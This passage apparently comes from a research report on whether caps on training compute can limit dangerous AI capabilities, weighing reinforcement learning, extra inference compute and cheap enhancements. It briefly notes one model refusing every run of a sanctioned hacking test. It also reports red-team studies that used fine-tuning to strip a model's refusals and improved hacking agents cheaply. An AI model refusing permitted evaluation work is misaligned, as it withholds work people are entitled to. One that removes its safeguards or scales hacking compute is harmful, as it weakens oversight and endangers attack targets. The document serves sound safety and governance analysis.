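In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that techniques other than pretraining mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly argues that pretraining gives the model its knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. OpenAI's return to improving pretraining, after about 18 months of RL on one base model, offers some support for this view. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent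 acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

RL's dependence on pretraining offers little protection if existing models already have enough pretraining for RL to make them dangerous. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. This is compatible with the chess formula, which implies that a better base model needs less RL to reach a given level, and today's base models are much better than those of 2024. RL therefore lowers the amount of pretraining at which a capability first appears, but some minimum amount is still necessary. Nobody has measured that minimum for a dangerous capability.

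### RL's share of frontier training

Developers seldom publish how they divide their compute, but the known figures have risen well past the 20% that post-training took for DeepSeek-R1. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that RL had used about as much compute as pretraining. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that the software company Cursor used more compute for RL on its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model, after a twentyfold increase in RL on the same base.

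Spending more than half of training compute on RL exceeds the optimum implied by the chess formula or Ord's exchange rate. Grok 4 and Composer 1.5 may have had inefficient training plans, or RL may now be more productive than it was for o1. Cursor also had a simpler reason to favor RL for Composer 1.5, since it was improving an existing base model.

If RL takes half of a model's training compute, counting it doubles the total, an increase of 0.3 orders of magnitude. That is small compared with the uncertainty about where danger begins. But a cap on pretraining alone would change what developers do, because they could still raise RL compute without limit. On Ord's exchange rate, 1,000 times more RL compute would be worth 10 times more pretraining compute. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that a limit on pretraining would push companies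 towards RL, which brings its own alignment problems. A cap on total compute, including RL, avoids most of these problems.

A frontier model can still have low total training compute. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Most of that year's Claude models would have fallen below the reporting threshold in the 2023 US order.

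A developer can also run more RL on a model that someone else pretrained. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model the company made with further RL on Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters that had already been through extensive RL for programming. The extra training added 5 to 6 points on many tests. On Terminal-Bench 4, a hard test of command-line work, it raised the score from 21.5% to 27.3%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%. The remaining gap could reflect OpenAI's better RL as well as its better pretraining.

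A cap therefore has to count the compute that went into the base model. If it counted only new compute, a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could use all of it for RL on a downloaded model pretrained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more. Based on the chess results, that model would start out stronger and improve faster than any model the developer could pretrain under the cap.

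## Extra compute at inference

Someone who can't train a model can still run an existing one for longer on each task. This doesn't change the weights or use any training compute, so a cap on training doesn't limit it. Here too, savings in training compute mean savings in pretraining and don't account for the compute used to run the model.

### Ways to use more compute

The simplest way to use more compute at inference is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. Each extra step gives it another chance to work something out, notice a mistake or change its approach. Reinforcement learning trains models to use the extra steps well.

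A long run can produce more text than a model can read at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), handled this by having the model summarise the older part of its record whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. The study allowed up to 30 million tokens for a single software task.

A user can also ask for many separate answers to the same question. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

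$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance in 5,000. The user then has to find the right answer among the wrong ones.

Majority voting samples many answers and submits the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a vote over a few hundred samples will almost always be right. But if one wrong answer turns up 40% of the time, more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong. Voting also needs answers short enough to compare, so it doesn't work for essays or long plans. The alternative is a verifier, a model or program that judges each answer separately.

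Search methods use the errors in some attempts to improve others, which independent sampling cannot do. In Tree of Thoughts, a scaffold from 2023, the model proposes several partial solutions, rates how promising each one is and continues from the best. One test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the search visited about 70 partial solutions per puzzle and used more than 100 times the compute of a single chain of reasoning. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) combines search with repeated sampling. At each point, the method either starts a new answer or refines an existing one, using feedback such as a failed software test.

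Several agents can also work in parallel, on separate parts of a job or on independent attempts at the whole job. This doesn't reduce the compute needed, but it shortens the wait. At 100 tokens a second, generating ten million tokens takes more than a day in one run, but less than three hours if they are split evenly across ten parallel runs.

### Small models with a good checker

The GPT-3 verifier described earlier shows how much selecting among a model's answers can improve performance. It allowed a model with under seven billion parameters to beat one with 175 billion. To train the verifier, Cobbe's team had the model write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 school mathematics problems, then fine-tuned a copy to predict which solutions were correct. This took about 0.05% of the compute used in pretraining.

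The verifier multiplied the compute needed for each answer from the small model by about 200, but the small model uses only 1/26 as much compute per token as the large one. The whole procedure therefore used about eight times as much inference compute as a single answer from the large model, but it reduced training compute more than 26-fold.

AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, sampled far more. It worked in four steps.

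1. A model wrote thousands of programs for each problem, and up to a million in the largest runs.
2. The system discarded every program that failed the example tests in the problem statement.
3. It grouped the remaining programs by how they behaved on further tests, which a second model had written.
4. It submitted one program from each of the ten largest groups and counted the problem as solved if any of them was correct.

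A 300-million-parameter model given a million samples per problem beat a 9-billion-parameter model given a thousand. The larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train, so Davidson and colleagues conclude that 1,000 times more samples helped more than 100 times more training compute. The smaller model uses about 30 times less compute per token, so if the programs were of similar length, its million samples used only about 33 times as much compute as the larger model's thousand.

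*Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025) measures coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves. Coverage often rose by a roughly constant number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in samples, over four orders of magnitude. Where a computer could check the answers, repeated samples from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat a single attempt by GPT-4o.

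The rise is steady because a test contains problems with very different values of $p$. The chance of solving any one problem levels off soon after $n$ passes $1/p$, but each tenfold increase in samples makes another group of problems likely to be solved.

Everything depends on the checker. Suppose that it accepts every right answer and also accepts a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

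$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, only 9% of the accepted answers are right. With the same checker, a stronger model that succeeds once in ten attempts reaches 92%. Taking more samples doesn't change either figure. If the checker wrongly accepts only one bad answer in 100,000, the weaker model reaches 99%.

A 2024 paper listed on the research catalogue OpenTrain also argues in its abstract that, with an imperfect checker, no amount of sampling from a weak model can match one answer from a sufficiently strong model. In its experiments, the best number of samples was often below ten, because the harm from wrong answers that passed the check outweighed the benefit of more attempts.

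Formal mathematics has almost no such errors, because a program such as Lean checks every step of a proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026, and that the Lean community verified the proof. The case doesn't isolate the effect of inference compute, but it shows that problems with checkable answers can be among the hardest in mathematics.

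### The exchange rate

The usual rule of thumb comes from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*. They expected that each technique could save about one order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute in exchange for somewhat more than one OOM of inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates of how far each trade can go:

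| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute | Where the models of the time stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model trained on more text | 1.2 OOM | 0.7 OOM | Least training |
| Pruning (removing parameters that matter little) | about 1 OOM | about 1 OOM | Least training |
| Tree search in games | 1.6 OOM | 1.6 OOM | Mixed |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOM | Least inference |
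| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 3 OOM | 6 OOM | Least inference |

The last column shows which trades can weaken a cap on training compute. Developers already trained the models of 2023 with as little compute as the top two techniques allow, so those techniques could only save inference compute. But the models answered in a single attempt, so all the savings from repeated sampling were still available. If answers took little effort to check, a user could run a model a million times and need 1,000 times less training compute.

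Some models have since moved along these curves, because reasoning models already generate long chains of thought and developers now favor small models trained on a lot of text. A developer under a cap who cared little about running costs could instead train a larger model on less text and reach the same performance with less training compute. On the 2023 figures, this could save up to 1.2 OOM.

The two worked examples needed less extra inference compute than the rule suggests. AlphaCode's sampling saved 2 orders of magnitude (OOM) of training compute for about 1.5 OOM of extra inference compute, and the verifier saved 1.4 OOM for about 0.9. Both examples involve problems with a definite right answer and come from the papers that introduced the techniques, so their trade-offs are probably better than average.

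### Running a capped model at great expense

Ord's other concern about training caps, besides the loop in which a model generates its own training data, is that someone could run a model trained below the cap with far more inference compute than usual. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times more inference compute. Its training compute would be exactly at the limit that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes.

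An earlier version of the essay, which Forethought published in February 2025, contains the formula behind the example:

$$\text{effective OOM} = \text{OOM of pretraining} + 0.7 \times \text{OOM of extra inference}$$

For this model, that gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. The 0.7 lies within the range Ord takes from earlier research, where 10 times more inference compute is worth 3 to 10 times more pretraining compute. The ends of this range would give 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP.

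The weak point is that Ord extrapolates the rate over four orders of magnitude of inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that repeated sampling stops helping after about one and a half orders of magnitude unless answers are easy to check. Even when answers are easy to check, their figures imply that four orders of magnitude more inference compute is equivalent to about two orders of magnitude more training compute, which would take the model to 10²⁶ FLOP.

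Ord acknowledges that current techniques often reach a plateau, beyond which extra compute adds nothing. One reply is that developers keep increasing the amount of compute a model can use before it reaches the plateau. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute per task as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, and scored up to 88% on a set of visual puzzles where o1-mini scored around 10%. But o3 had also been through much more reinforcement learning. The comparison shows that a better-trained model can use a very large compute budget, but it is little evidence of how o1-mini would have done with the same budget.

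In the February version of his essay, Ord used a heading that described inference scaling as "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds. In the October version, he writes instead that it complicates the strategy, and he stresses that the most capable models will probably still be those trained with the most compute, because they benefit from extra inference too.

### Public test results from August 2026

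Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument on public results from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. The study covered four tests: GPQA Diamond (science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each test, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into eight bands by number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

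Scores flattened out at high token counts in every half-year release period. Models with more training compute, as estimated by Epoch AI, scored higher at any given number of tokens. Curves joining the combinations of training compute and tokens that produced similar scores were roughly L-shaped. A developer can exchange one kind of compute for the other near the bend of the L, but along the arms, adding more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

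Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training compute sets an upper limit on what inference scaling can achieve. On GPQA Diamond, models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP reached with 111,300. The post gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

Even 1.2 OOM probably overstates the extra inference compute, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If both models were compute-optimal in size, the one with ten times the training compute would have about three times as many parameters. The smaller model would then use about 14 times as many tokens but only about 4.6 times as much inference compute, or 0.7 OOM. Token counts don't include this saving, though its size varies among actual models because many use only part of their parameters for each token.

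The plateaus are weaker evidence than they look because most of the points on a curve come from different models, so the curve doesn't show what would happen to one model with a larger budget. A run that used many tokens and scored poorly may come from a verbose model. Some flattening is also inevitable on tests where the best models approach 100%. The comparison by training compute has a similar problem, because the models with the most training compute also tend to be newer and have better algorithms.

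The comparison also used small token budgets. The token counts cover a full run of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, so the smaller models used about 8,000 tokens per question if each run answered every question once. Ord's factor of 10,000 would turn an ordinary thousand-token answer into ten million tokens.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison. They were released on the same day with public weights, and the larger took about nine times as much compute to train. Each model has adjustable reasoning effort, so Ruiloba Portilla could measure how the same weights performed with more tokens. The larger model scored higher at every budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as many points as the smaller model for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model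 gained more.

Across the tests, the larger model's advantage in using extra tokens tended to be greater on harder questions. These results point against the claim in the post's closing discussion that inference replaces training compute most effectively on harder tasks. If a small model gains little from extra tokens on hard problems, extra tokens substitute poorly for training there and work best on problems the small model can nearly solve anyway. This is somewhat reassuring for a cap, since dangerous tasks are likely to be hard. But the slopes come from only two effort settings per model, and a single pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule.

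The largest gap in the analysis, which Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges, is that it measures single runs and leaves out repeated sampling followed by filtering, the technique with by far the largest savings in the 2023 table. Epoch AI makes a similar point about Ord's own estimates, which mostly reflect longer reasoning and so may understate what extra inference compute can do. The August data are therefore evidence of how far longer thinking can take a model, but not of what the same model could do with a million attempts and a reliable checker.

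### When longer runs keep helping

McFadyen and colleagues ran the same models at much larger budgets. Six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, worked on five tests in the same simple scaffold. Each model could submit an answer, continue working and submit again, up to 999 times. In half of the runs the model received feedback on whether each submission was correct, and in the other half it received only confirmation that its answer was saved. A run counted as a success if any submission was right.

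The table gives the average gain, in percentage points, from raising the usual budget to the study's budget. The last column shows the gain from splitting the larger budget among ten attempts instead of using it all in one.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
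| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

The usual budgets on the two software tests are already large, so the small gains there don't mean that compute matters little. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on these tests by about 25%. TerminalBench scores were still rising for all six models when the budget ran out. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems and varied widely between models.

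On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens, because doctors wrote the scoring rules and the models had no way to test their advice. The 28-point gain from ten attempts came from keeping the best of the ten answers, which the researchers picked with a grader that knew the scoring rules. A user without such a grader would have to guess which answer was best.

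On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25 points when the model got feedback on whether it was right, and 9 points when it didn't. Someone trying to break into a computer system gets this kind of feedback from the system itself, and AISI's budgets for hacking tests are even higher. Someone working with a pathogen has to run a laboratory experiment for each check, so extra inference compute should lower the training compute needed for hacking by more than it does for biological weapons.

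A plateau can also come from the test's rules. Many tests stop a run after a fixed number of steps or hours, so scores flatten even if the model could have continued. McFadyen and colleagues avoided most of these limits but ended a run when a model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, this rule ended more than 90% of unsuccessful runs. The models in those runs had stopped producing new answers long before they used up their tokens.

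Restarting such a run can help, but less with newer models. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. The two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving earlier than their successors, which supports Ruiloba Portilla's claim that the limit depends on the model. But the limit may not depend mainly on training compute, because better algorithms and more reinforcement learning can raise it without a larger pretraining run. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores on AIME and Humanity's Last Exam peaked at higher token counts over time. A plateau measured in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to where a model of the same size would level off in 2030.

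Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens with which any agent succeeded grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Tasks that take a person a minute needed thousands of tokens and hour-long tasks needed millions. AISI estimates that week-long tasks need billions. The relationship is loose and comes from only two fields, but it implies that a model tested with a budget of a few million tokens will fail week-long tasks even if it could do them with more.

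### Who can pay

A company with many customers has good reason not to use these methods to the full. Suppose that reducing training compute by $\beta$ orders of magnitude requires $\alpha$ more orders of magnitude of inference compute for the same performance. With $T$ for the current training compute and $I$ for the inference compute summed over all users, moving along this trade by a step $t$ changes the total to

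$$10^{-\beta t}\,T + 10^{\alpha t}\,I$$

When total compute is as low as possible, shifting a little between training and inference doesn't reduce it further, which gives $\alpha I = \beta T$. If a tenfold increase in one kind of compute makes up for a tenfold cut in the other, the company should use equal amounts of each. In Epoch AI's example, a company that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference could use 10 on each instead, with the same performance and about a fifth of the total. A popular model's inference compute is spread over many answers, so companies use a lot of compute to train it and a modest amount per answer. A user with only a few tasks can therefore use much more compute on each.

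A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at the compute-optimal size has about 90 billion parameters, so a thousand-token answer takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A task given 10,000 times as much compute takes 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about five hours on one H100 chip running at a tenth of its peak speed. The cluster of sixteen H100s described earlier, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, could handle around 500 of these tasks a week. A billion-token run, roughly what AISI's estimate implies for a week of skilled human work, would take this cluster a little over a day.

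A company could not offer the same service to the public. If 100 million people each made one request a day at 10,000 times the ordinary compute, the model would use 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP daily, or 180 times its training compute. That would take about 20 million H100s running at a tenth of peak speed. But a state or criminal group that wants only a few answers could afford the method.

Ord draws a similar distinction for stolen models. If performance depends heavily on inference compute, a thief who wants to run a rival service gains less from the weights, because running the model becomes the main expense. But stealing weights becomes more useful to a thief who wants high performance on a few tasks, such as finding information needed for a chemical or biological weapon, because more models are good enough to be worth stealing. The same applies to models with public weights.

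More people can also afford a given capability as its cost falls. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by only a factor of three in those eight months. At the fast end of Epoch AI's estimate, a task that costs $50,000 at first would cost $500 two years later.

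Part of this decline comes from newer and distilled models, which a strict cap would slow down. The cost of running a fixed set of weights falls only as chips and inference software improve. Even so, a government that judges a model safe because only a wealthy state could afford to run it at full strength can't assume this will stay true for as long as copies of the weights exist.

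## Gains measured on dangerous tasks

Most published compute-equivalent gains come from tests of mathematics, science or programming. Governments, however, would cap training compute to prevent models that can help with a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon, or that can automate AI research. Researchers have tried a few enhancements on such tasks, mostly on hacking, where harmless practice targets are easy to build. They report test scores, which can be converted into training compute only with extra assumptions, and in some cases not at all. As before, a compute-equivalent gain is a multiple of pretraining compute alone.

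### Hacking on a small budget

Most hacking tests use capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model attacks a deliberately vulnerable program or file to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much someone with little money could improve a hacking agent. They started with Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in an existing scaffold, and allowed eight hours of computing on an H100 chip, which cost less than $36. They assumed the attacker had no stronger model to learn from and no expert advice.

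The agent initially solved 58% of 36 challenges from a competition for high-school students, with one attempt at each. Wei and colleagues then compared five improvements: more attempts, more steps per attempt, fine-tuning on the model's own successes, letting the model redesign its scaffold, and letting it rewrite its instructions after each failure. Rewriting the instructions helped most, raising the score to above 80%, a relative gain of more than 40%.

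Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on only 33 successful attempts, collected from a separate set of challenges. Five training passes over this data improved the model on challenges it had never seen. After ten passes, its attempts had become too similar, which lowered its score when it could make many attempts.

Eight hours at the chip's peak speed is about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. According to Ruiloba Portilla, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal would require developers to declare training runs above 10²² FLOP. This run is more than 300 times smaller than that, so they would not have to declare it.

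The study can't give a compute-equivalent gain because it used only one model. The odds of solving a challenge roughly tripled, but converting that into training compute would require the scores of larger, unenhanced Qwen models on the same 36 challenges in the same scaffold. The model was also weak by later standards and the challenges were easy, so the 40% figure is better evidence that cheap improvements exist than of how large they would be today.

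### Larger token budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best data on newer models. Its March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, gave models up to 50 million tokens per challenge. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the first 10 million tokens. An average run at the full budget cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In the later analysis by McFadyen and colleagues, all ten models were still improving on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag challenges at 50 million tokens.

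AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking, here at an 80% success rate. It puts the best models' horizon at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. These estimates allow a crude conversion into training compute.

1. The horizon grew sevenfold, which is about 2.8 doublings.
2. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months at a fixed budget, so 2.8 doublings correspond to about 13 months of progress.
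3. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, or about 20-fold in 13 months.

On these assumptions, using 20 times more tokens has about the same effect as using 20 times more training compute. The second figure falls to about 6 if we count only the growth in training compute and leave out better methods. The rate was similar on the science questions in Ruiloba Portilla's data, where 14 times more tokens made up for ten times less training compute. So the relationship between tokens and training compute found on ordinary tests seems to carry over to hacking, and it holds there at much larger budgets.

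The conversion could easily be wrong by a factor of several. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. Much recent progress came from reinforcement learning, so a month of progress doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of pretraining. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in spring 2026, also beat the 4.7-month trend. If progress has sped up, 2.8 doublings take less time and the equivalent training compute is probably smaller.

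Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget. AISI finds that the trend in horizons over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An estimate from 2025 models would therefore understate how much extra tokens help later ones.

### Attacks with many steps

Real attacks chain many steps together, but a capture-the-flag challenge tests one skill at a time, so AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to take over. The best known, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

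In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, and was still improving when the token budget ran out. A later version finished 6 of 10 runs and completed a second range that the earlier version had failed to finish. With ten runs each, the difference between three and six could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the second range. A danger estimate based on the first version of a model can therefore be out of date within weeks.

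By December 2026 AISI needed a harder test. Its newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run with their safeguards switched off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. These results can't be used to calculate a compute-equivalent gain, because success jumped from never to always with no gradual rise to measure. But they show that a test whose steps all depend on one another can give little warning.

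Google's Big Sleep is an early example of what a scaffold can add. It connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and in 2024 it became the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers, according to Goemans and colleagues. This gain is hard to convert into an equivalent amount of training compute. A single discovery doesn't provide a score to plot against training compute, and a bare model of any size can't run a program to confirm a suspected flaw, so there may be no bare model that matches Big Sleep's performance.

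Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the objection that Big Sleep and similar systems used models at or near the frontier, which suggests that the model still limits what a scaffold can do. They reply that enhancements let more people reach a dangerous level even if the best achievable level stays the same. That reply matters more than the objection for a cap on training compute, because the cap depends on the weakest model that someone could make dangerous.

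### Worst-case fine-tuning

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with strong technical skills, excellent training software and a budget of at least a million dollars, but who couldn't train such a model from scratch. The researchers first used reinforcement learning to stop the model refusing dangerous requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, while scores on general science questions stayed about the same. They then trained one version further on biology tasks using a web browser, and another on hacking.

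The biology version improved substantially on many tests. On long written questions about biological threats, it passed the approximate score of human experts, while the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. It scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, despite extra training for that skill. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and beat DeepSeek-R1 with a browser by 3 to 5 points.

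OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the fine-tuned model didn't reach the company's "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI wanted to release the model, but it also published the test's main weaknesses: the training dataset was small, the scaffolds were simple, and the rival open models hadn't received the same fine-tuning.

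Wallace and colleagues trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, but its score on professional-level challenges changed by less than the margin of error. Nothing else they tried added more than four points. Neither o3 nor any version of the model completed a simulated network attack without hints. Most failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon, which the released model had already been trained extensively to avoid.

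The 40% improvement that Wei and colleagues got for $36 isn't directly comparable with this result. They started with an older model that hadn't been trained to reason at length, used easier challenges, and counted repeated attempts as an improvement. OpenAI started with a model whose developers had already built in much of what an attacker could add. Gains from prompting and scaffolds also shrank once developers trained newer models to work that way.

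The biology results can't be converted into training compute either. Much of the improvement came from removing refusals, and a model trained with ten times the compute would also score zero if it refused every question. Refusals also affect public hacking scores. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on capture-the-flag challenges because it refused in all 117 runs. A series of models of different sizes, all without refusals, would be a useful baseline, but Wallace and colleagues concentrated on one size.

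They don't report the compute used for fine-tuning, but their hypothetical budget of a million dollars allows a rough estimate. At the $4.50 an hour implied by Wei and colleagues' figures, it would buy about 220,000 hours on an H100. Reinforcement learning at 5–20% of the chip's peak speed would use between 4 × 10²² and 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP in that time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal would also prohibit post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, so an attacker with this budget could do most or all of the work within the limit.

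*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case fine-tuning tests necessary before a developer releases weights, since ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what a modified model can do. Such tests matter more as open models catch up. AISI reported in July 2026 that open models trailed the frontier on some hacking tests by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. That comparison excludes the jump that came with Mythos Preview. The same month, a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American government testing bodies, found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models at developing working attacks and on The Last Ones.

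### AI research

Direct evidence is scarcest for AI research, the capability that most worries many advocates of a cap. Wallace and colleagues left it out because gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and they doubted fine-tuning would change that.

Software engineering is the nearest substitute, and tokens beyond the usual budgets helped on some tests there and hardly at all on others. AISI also cites Epoch AI's MirrorCode, in which a model rebuilds an existing program from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks, and made progress that earlier models couldn't. MirrorCode is an unusually favorable case for extra tokens because a rebuilt program is easy to compare with the original.

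AI research includes plenty of checkable work, such as making training code run faster. Choosing which idea to pursue is harder to check, because testing an idea may require a training run that takes weeks and many chips. A strict cap on training compute would limit those experiments too, so extra inference compute would speed up the programming more than the research as a whole. The overall speedup would depend on how well results from small experiments carry over to large models. A forecaster could reasonably use gains measured on programming tests for the engineering part, but there is no measured gain to use for the rest.

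### Tasks that are cheap to check

The differences between these fields depend largely on how easily a model can check whether it has succeeded. Wei and colleagues argue that an attacker gains most from extra compute when success is obvious and the attacker can start again from the same point after a failure.

Searching for flaws in a program meets both conditions if the attacker has a copy, because they can run it in private and try again as often as their budget allows. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to gpt-oss's results and estimated that it would solve 75% of the professional-level challenges at least once if given 367 attempts at each. They note that a well-resourced group could make that many attempts on open-source code, but that hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably expose the attacker.

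An attack on a live network meets only the first condition, because accounts lock after several wrong passwords and administrators block suspicious addresses. AISI's ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so results like those on The Last Ones probably overstate what extra tokens achieve against a well-defended target. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested the effect of defenders, using AI agents on both sides. Attacking agents succeeded 41–100% of the time on undefended networks. With Claude Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker captured none of 15 machines in 48 minutes in one scenario. In another, it captured 45% fewer machines and took three times as long to break in.

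Defenders seem to gain less from extra compute than attackers do. Kassianik and colleagues ran DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open model, on attack and defense tasks. On 39 capture-the-flag challenges, raising the spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per challenge increased its score from 76.1% to 86.4%. On investigations of past attacks, raising the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its score from 73.0% to 73.9%. An investigator has to choose the right searches in a huge set of records and usually can't tell from the records alone whether the answer is right.

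The attacking score was higher than that of Claude Opus 4.8, which solved 76.2% at the same $2.10 limit with about a sixth as many tool calls. This looks like a cheap model making up for less training by working longer, and if we knew both models' training compute, the comparison would give a rough bound on the gain. But DeepSeek's models may also have learned from larger ones, and refusals ended some of Opus's runs. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% with even fewer tool calls than Opus, so working longer didn't close the whole gap.

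Biology meets neither condition, because each check is a laboratory experiment that takes time and uses up materials. Wallace and colleagues tried majority voting, which helped so much on mathematics problems, on a multiple-choice biology test and found that it did not improve gpt-oss's results. If the model is wrong about a laboratory technique, most of its samples are likely to be wrong in the same way. The large gains from sampling on mathematics tests are therefore a fairly good guide to gains in finding software flaws, but a poor guide to gains in biology. Gains from better data or from tools such as a browser depend less on checking, so they may carry over to biology better.

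### Missing data and restricted assets

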